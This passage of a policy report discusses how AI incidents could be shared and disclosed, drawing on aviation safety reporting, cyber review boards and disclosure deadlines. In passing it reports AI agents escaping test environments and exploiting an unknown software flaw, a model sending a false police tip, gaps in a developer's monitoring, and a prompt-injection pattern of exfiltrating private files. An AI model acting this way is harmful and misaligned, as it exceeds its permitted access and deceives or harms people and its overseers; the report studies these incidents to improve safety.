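The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has an agreement under which member companies share information about flaws that could compromise safety or security, unauthorized access to models or manipulation of them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI among the participants. The institute found that details of the agreement's implementation and use were unclear.

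Irregular's fault was a fair test of the arrangement because it affected the same four developers. According to the accounts described earlier, three of them learned about their cases from Irregular. The Forum may have helped in ways its members have not made public, but so far its effect on anyone's security is unknown.

Organizations outside a members' group also miss its warnings. The UK's AISI started its risky tests a day after Anthropic had identified its own incidents. A warning shared only among developers would not have reached AISI, Wikimedia or the many smaller companies that build agents on other firms' models.

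Members of a private sharing group can tell each other things they would never publish, especially while a flaw is still unfixed. They can also exclude a company that takes information without contributing any, which isn't possible with a public website. But the group would have to publish a version of this information for outsiders once its members were safe, as ChainSecurity did in decentralized finance.

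Many industries have a wider version of such a group, called an information sharing and analysis center, which collects reports from companies and sends out warnings. In July 2025, the US government's AI Action Plan called for a center for AI. In November 2026, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still listed incident information sharing as an area for future work. A center open to any organization that runs agents would reach more peers than the Forum can, though members might trust it with less information.

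### Protection for those who report

In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA has run since 1976, collects warnings about hazards from pilots, controllers and mechanics. NASA has no power to punish them. Its staff remove identifying details from the reports and alert the people who can fix the hazard. Someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, but this protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

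Protection is also compatible with a legal duty to report. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest EU Regulation 376/2014 as a model for Article 73. The regulation combines compulsory and voluntary reporting of aviation incidents and requires the removal of identifying details. It also follows the principle of "just culture," under which people are not punished for honest mistakes but remain answerable for gross negligence and deliberate violations. International aviation rules also require no-blame investigations of near misses, according to *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026).

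ASRS has received more than two million reports, so people are willing to use it, but the reports' effect on safety at other airlines is harder to measure. The number of voluntary reports about a hazard depends on people's willingness to write them, so it can rise while the hazard becomes rarer. Flying also became safer for many other reasons over the same period.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests liability protection or "good faith" credit with regulators for AI firms that disclose near misses. This would protect companies, whereas aviation's ASRS mainly protects individuals. A developer could run a reckless test, report what went wrong, and claim protection from the consequences. Anonymity would also be weak. If only five companies run a certain kind of test, readers could narrow the source of an unnamed report to those five.

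Lawmakers could answer the first objection by keeping the protection narrow. A regulator might agree not to base a fine on the contents of a report filed promptly, while victims could still sue using logs and other evidence. Late reports and deliberate violations would get no protection. Anonymity is harder to protect for the largest developers, but the problem is much smaller for the thousands of companies that use agents in ordinary work. A reporting system like ASRS for those companies could collect many more near misses than the developers have, and few readers could guess which company had sent a given report.

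Individuals also need protection. SB 53 protects some employees who report dangers, but LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the law gives no protection from retaliation to outside organizations that evaluate models. A contractor in Irregular's position might therefore risk losing its largest customers if it reported what it found in their tests.

### Independent investigators

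From 2022 the United States had a Cyber Safety Review Board, where officials and private security experts investigated major incidents together. It published three reviews. The last, in April 2024, examined how hackers linked to China had entered the Microsoft email accounts of senior US officials. The board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion, criticized the company's security culture, and addressed some of its recommendations to all cloud providers. Microsoft promised extensive changes after this breach of its own systems, but nobody seems to have measured how many other providers followed the advice.

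In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into US phone companies. The board rested on an executive order and the department's decisions, so a new administration could easily end its work. It also lacked the power to demand evidence, and some of its members worked for competitors of the companies under review. Its review of the Microsoft intrusion appeared almost nine months after the company disclosed the intrusion, a long time for similar organizations to wait for the findings.

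The National Transportation Safety Board avoids most of these weaknesses. Congress established it and gave it power to obtain evidence, and it can issue urgent safety recommendations long before its final report. A similar board for AI would need people who understand the models, many of whom work for the developers. It would also have to choose which incidents to investigate, because it could not handle many if it spent a year on each.

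METR's reviews in 2026 are the closest thing AI has to independent incident investigations. Anthropic found its fourth incident while collecting records for METR, and testers from METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring. These findings help the company under review, but it is too early to know whether other developers have changed anything because of them. METR can review a company only by invitation, and the company can limit what it examines, as OpenAI did by asking about a single week. Still, an invited reviewer can start within weeks and see transcripts that the company would not publish. A company could make these reviews more useful to other developers by agreeing beforehand that the reviewer may publish any lesson that applies to them.

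### The price of speaking first

Companies that disclosed incidents in 2026 faced letters from members of Congress, questions from regulators and public criticism. Two days after Meta's announcement in August, Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) sent the company 18 questions, most of them with several parts. She thanked Meta for sharing its preliminary findings and asked for complete transcripts, a time-stamped account of the incident, and details of any earlier undisclosed incidents. Google had known about its own cases for about a week by then but had not told the public, so she had no disclosure from Google to ask about.

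These were reasonable questions, and the answers could help other developers if Meta made them public. But a company watching this could conclude that silence is cheaper. Suppose disclosing an incident costs a company 1 unit in legal fees, staff time and bad press, while being found out later costs 3. Silence is then cheaper on average if the chance of discovery is below one in three. Halving the cost of disclosure would lower that threshold to one in six.

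The law currently does little to raise the chance of discovery. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that SB 53 provides no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on the press, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. New York's penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. California counts a frontier developer as large if its yearly revenue is above $500 million, and $1 million is 0.2% of that. A company of that size probably worries more about embarrassment and lost customers than about the fine.

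Detail adds to the cost of disclosure, because a candid report can also help a plaintiff or prosecutor, as Hoefer observes.

Lawmakers could change some of this without passing a law. If Blunt Rochester had sent her questions to every developer known to have hired Irregular, Google would have had to answer them in August too, and Meta would have been at less of a disadvantage for speaking first. Regulators could also impose smaller fines on developers that report incidents promptly and usefully, and larger fines on those that conceal them.

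### Starting the clock

Reporting deadlines usually start when a company learns of an incident, so even a strict deadline can allow a long delay. Only better monitoring shortens the time before discovery. Hoefer describes how one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. California's 15-day deadline runs from discovery, so even if the state's law had covered this incident, the 15 days would not have started for about two months.

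New York gives developers 72 hours to report from when they determine that an incident has occurred, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*. This leaves more room for interpretation, because a company could investigate for weeks before deciding that the legal definition applies. It would be safer to start the 72 hours when staff first have good reason to suspect an incident, provided the first report can be short and open to correction. California's SB 53 already allows developers to amend their reports.

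A 72-hour limit on warning others would have made little difference in Anthropic's case, because Anthropic called Irregular three days after identifying its first three incidents. The limit would not have helped AISI, which had begun its tests two days before that call. Only a warning within hours could have helped AISI, and Anthropic would have had to send it before fully understanding what had happened.

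Publishing quickly also leads to mistakes, as when Anthropic had to revise its July explanation in September. The best compromise is to publish in stages. *Key Practices* lists three reporting steps: coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and then sharing information publicly. A company could follow that order within a week. It would first tell the organizations it knows are exposed, because the notification trials show the value of naming the affected system. Within days it would publish a short notice explaining what conditions put others at risk and what to search for in their logs. The full postmortem could follow a month or two later, with corrections marked and sent to everyone who received the first warning.

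### When to hold back the details

How long to withhold an attack method depends on whether attackers already have it and whether anyone is working on a fix. Irregular's open connection involved no secret technique, so a public warning to check test environments gave attackers almost no help. OpenAI's agents had used a previously unknown software flaw, and publishing the method before the maintainer had a patch would have endangered everyone who used that software. The broader warning that agents might escape could still be published immediately. Silence is also reasonable when one organization can quickly remove the weakness for everyone, as TrueUSD's issuer did.

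Publishers cannot wait until every peer has installed a fix. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives a vendor 90 days to release a patch and users another 30 days to install it before publishing technical details. After the July 2006 Apache updates, about 90% of the organizations studied would still have been vulnerable 30 days later. Waiting longer would have protected some of them, but it would also have delayed anyone who needed the details to find the same mistake in their own code. Attackers can often work out the method from the patch anyway.

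A fixed period works less well for prompt injection, because there may never be a complete patch. A publisher could immediately describe the dangerous combination of abilities, such as reading emails from strangers and sending out private files, and tell users to require approval for outgoing messages. It could withhold the exact wording of the attack until the vendors it has warned have had time to respond. It should announce a date for releasing that wording, since vendors have little reason to hurry without one.
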